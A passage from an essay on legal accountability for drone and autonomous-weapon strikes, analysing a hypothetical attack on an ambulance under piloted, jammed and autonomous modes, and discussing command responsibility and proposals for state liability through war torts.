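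More autonomy in choosing targets therefore tends to widen the responsibility gap, while keeping an operator in name only creates a moral crumple zone. Adding a control link can narrow the gap if it gives someone a real choice. When Russia fitted cameras and radios to its Gerans, it created operators who could be guilty of war crimes committed during the flight. Distance alone matters less, since Kherson's drone operators were kilometres away but showed clearer intent than a soldier standing beside an autonomous gun might.

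In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that calling a person "in the loop" does not settle who answers for harm. He objects that the phrase sets no minimum standard for the quality of that person's involvement and diverts attention from people who shaped the decision earlier. He wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard and apply it from development through use. For an investigator, this means examining who wrote the target list and who tested the software, as well as who pressed the button.

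### One strike in three versions

Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres per second hits a white van on a farm road and kills a nurse and two patients. The van has a red cross on its rear doors, but the cross comes into view only when the van turns, five seconds before impact, with the drone 125 metres away.

In the piloted version, the operator steers until the end. An operator who needs two seconds to notice the cross and turn away has three seconds to spare. One who recognises the cross and continues has deliberately attacked a medical vehicle. If the operator missed the cross while looking at the battery reading, this is probably negligence and a matter for military discipline. The commander is also responsible if they did nothing after earlier, similar attacks came to light.

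In the jammed version, the operator locks on to the van from 400 metres, reasonably believing that it is carrying ammunition. Jamming then blocks the operator's commands. The cross appears 11 seconds later, when nobody can stop the drone. The operator is not guilty of attacking a medical vehicle, because the operator chose to attack before there was any sign that the van was one. An investigator would ask whether the commander knew that ambulances used the road and that jamming would make the attack impossible to call off.

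The video could still reach the operator while the commands failed to reach the drone. A recording would then show the cross on the screen for five seconds while the drone flew on, just as it would if the operator had attacked on purpose. Without a record of the link, a court might convict an operator who was trying to turn the drone away, or a guilty operator could claim that the link had failed.

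In the *autonomous version*, a commander sends the drone to search four square kilometres for half an hour and attack army lorries. Its software mistakes the van for an army lorry, and nobody sees the van before the drone hits it. The operator who launched the drone is probably innocent if the orders seemed lawful. The commander is guilty if the search area obviously contained civilian traffic and the commander knew the drone could not tell it from army lorries. If tests had shown the drone to be reliable on such roads, perhaps nobody is criminally responsible.

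| What to establish | Piloted to impact | Link lost after lock | Target chosen by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Whether the operator was really steering | When the operator locked on, and whether the software allowed cancellation | Who switched on the search, and with what authority |
| Link status | Whether commands reached the drone in the last five seconds | When commands stopped, and whether video continued | Whether the drone had a link that anyone could have used to stop it |
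| Video seen | Whether the operator could make out the cross | What the van looked like at the moment of lock | Whether anyone saw the van at all |
| Time available | Five seconds after the cross appeared | The time before lock, since none was left afterwards | How old the commander's information about the area was |
| Software version | Whether the software delayed the picture | Whether it kept following the same van | Which version misidentified the van, and what errors testers had found |

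An investigator would also need to see the interface the operator used. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for a United Nations research institute, explains that operators use the interface to monitor a weapon and to deactivate or override it. The interface gives them control only if it is usable and they have trained on it. A log might record that an abort button was available for 12 seconds, but not that the operator had to open two menus to find it.

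The time between launch and attack can be much longer than in this example. Bode and Watts report that current loitering munitions for use against people can fly for 15 minutes to six hours. A commander who checked a road for ambulances at noon may know very little about who is using it at five o'clock.

### Whether existing command responsibility is enough

Some legal writers think existing law is adequate if commanders keep real control over their weapons. Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, and Carolyn Sharp, a law student there, make this case in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*. They expect states to field fully autonomous weapons and argue that command responsibility must continue to apply, so states should build in ways for a person to step back in and override the machine. They write that a commander without at least an off switch cannot be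 responsible for a weapon that goes wrong.

Taken literally, this would excuse the commander in the jammed version, who could not stop the drone. But the commander may have launched it knowing that it would continue after losing its link. That choice would be easier to judge if commanders had a duty to know each weapon's modes and lost-link behaviour. A commander who had trained on the drone could not plausibly claim surprise when it carried on, and one who had skipped the training would have breached that duty.

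Such a duty would mostly help to prove the commander's own recklessness. It would not supply the guilty subordinate that command responsibility traditionally requires. It also would not help much when a well-tested drone makes a mistake that nobody has seen before, because a commander can know that a search mode exists without knowing that it will confuse a particular van with a lorry.

Jensen and Sharp would also penalise a person who overrides the machine without justification and makes matters worse. They accept that people already hesitate to contradict computers, and they want states to encourage people to do so when necessary. These aims partly conflict, because an operator with four seconds to decide may find it safer to let the machine continue, unless wrongly failing to intervene carries a similar penalty.

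### War torts

Crootof proposes new rules that would make states compensate victims without anyone having to prove a crime. Her 2016 article defines *war torts* as serious violations of the laws of war that give rise to state responsibility. She wants states to be strictly liable for the autonomous weapons they field, so victims would not have to prove carelessness either. States have the money to compensate them, and having to pay might discourage states from using unreliable weapons.

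She also thinks states might accept liability more readily if it did not label them criminals. The United States offered to compensate the families of the Flight 655 victims soon after the shootdown, while rejecting accusations of a massacre. It also paid about $32 million to civilians harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Those payments were voluntary, so they are weak evidence that states would agree to a binding rule.

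A rule that imposed strict liability only for autonomous weapons would work badly for weapons that can change mode. After a wrongful attack, a state could try to avoid strict liability by saying that an operator had approved the target, and the victims would rarely have the logs to disprove it. The rule would also give armies a reason to keep an operator who approves everything. That would reduce the state's liability and make the operator a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

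Crootof's later *War Torts* (2022) addresses a problem that affects weapons at every level of autonomy. Under current international law, nobody is liable for civilian harm that is lawful but unintended. If the operator in the jammed version made a reasonable decision, the nurse's family may be owed nothing, even though the state's drone killed her. Liability for all unintended civilian harm would spare the family from proving which mode the drone was in, though the mode would still matter in any criminal trial.

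Compensation would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to be responsible for the decision to kill. Compensation also requires a forum that can make a state pay. The United States contested the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over Flight 655 before settling, and Russia answered none of the Commission's questions about the drone attacks in Kherson.
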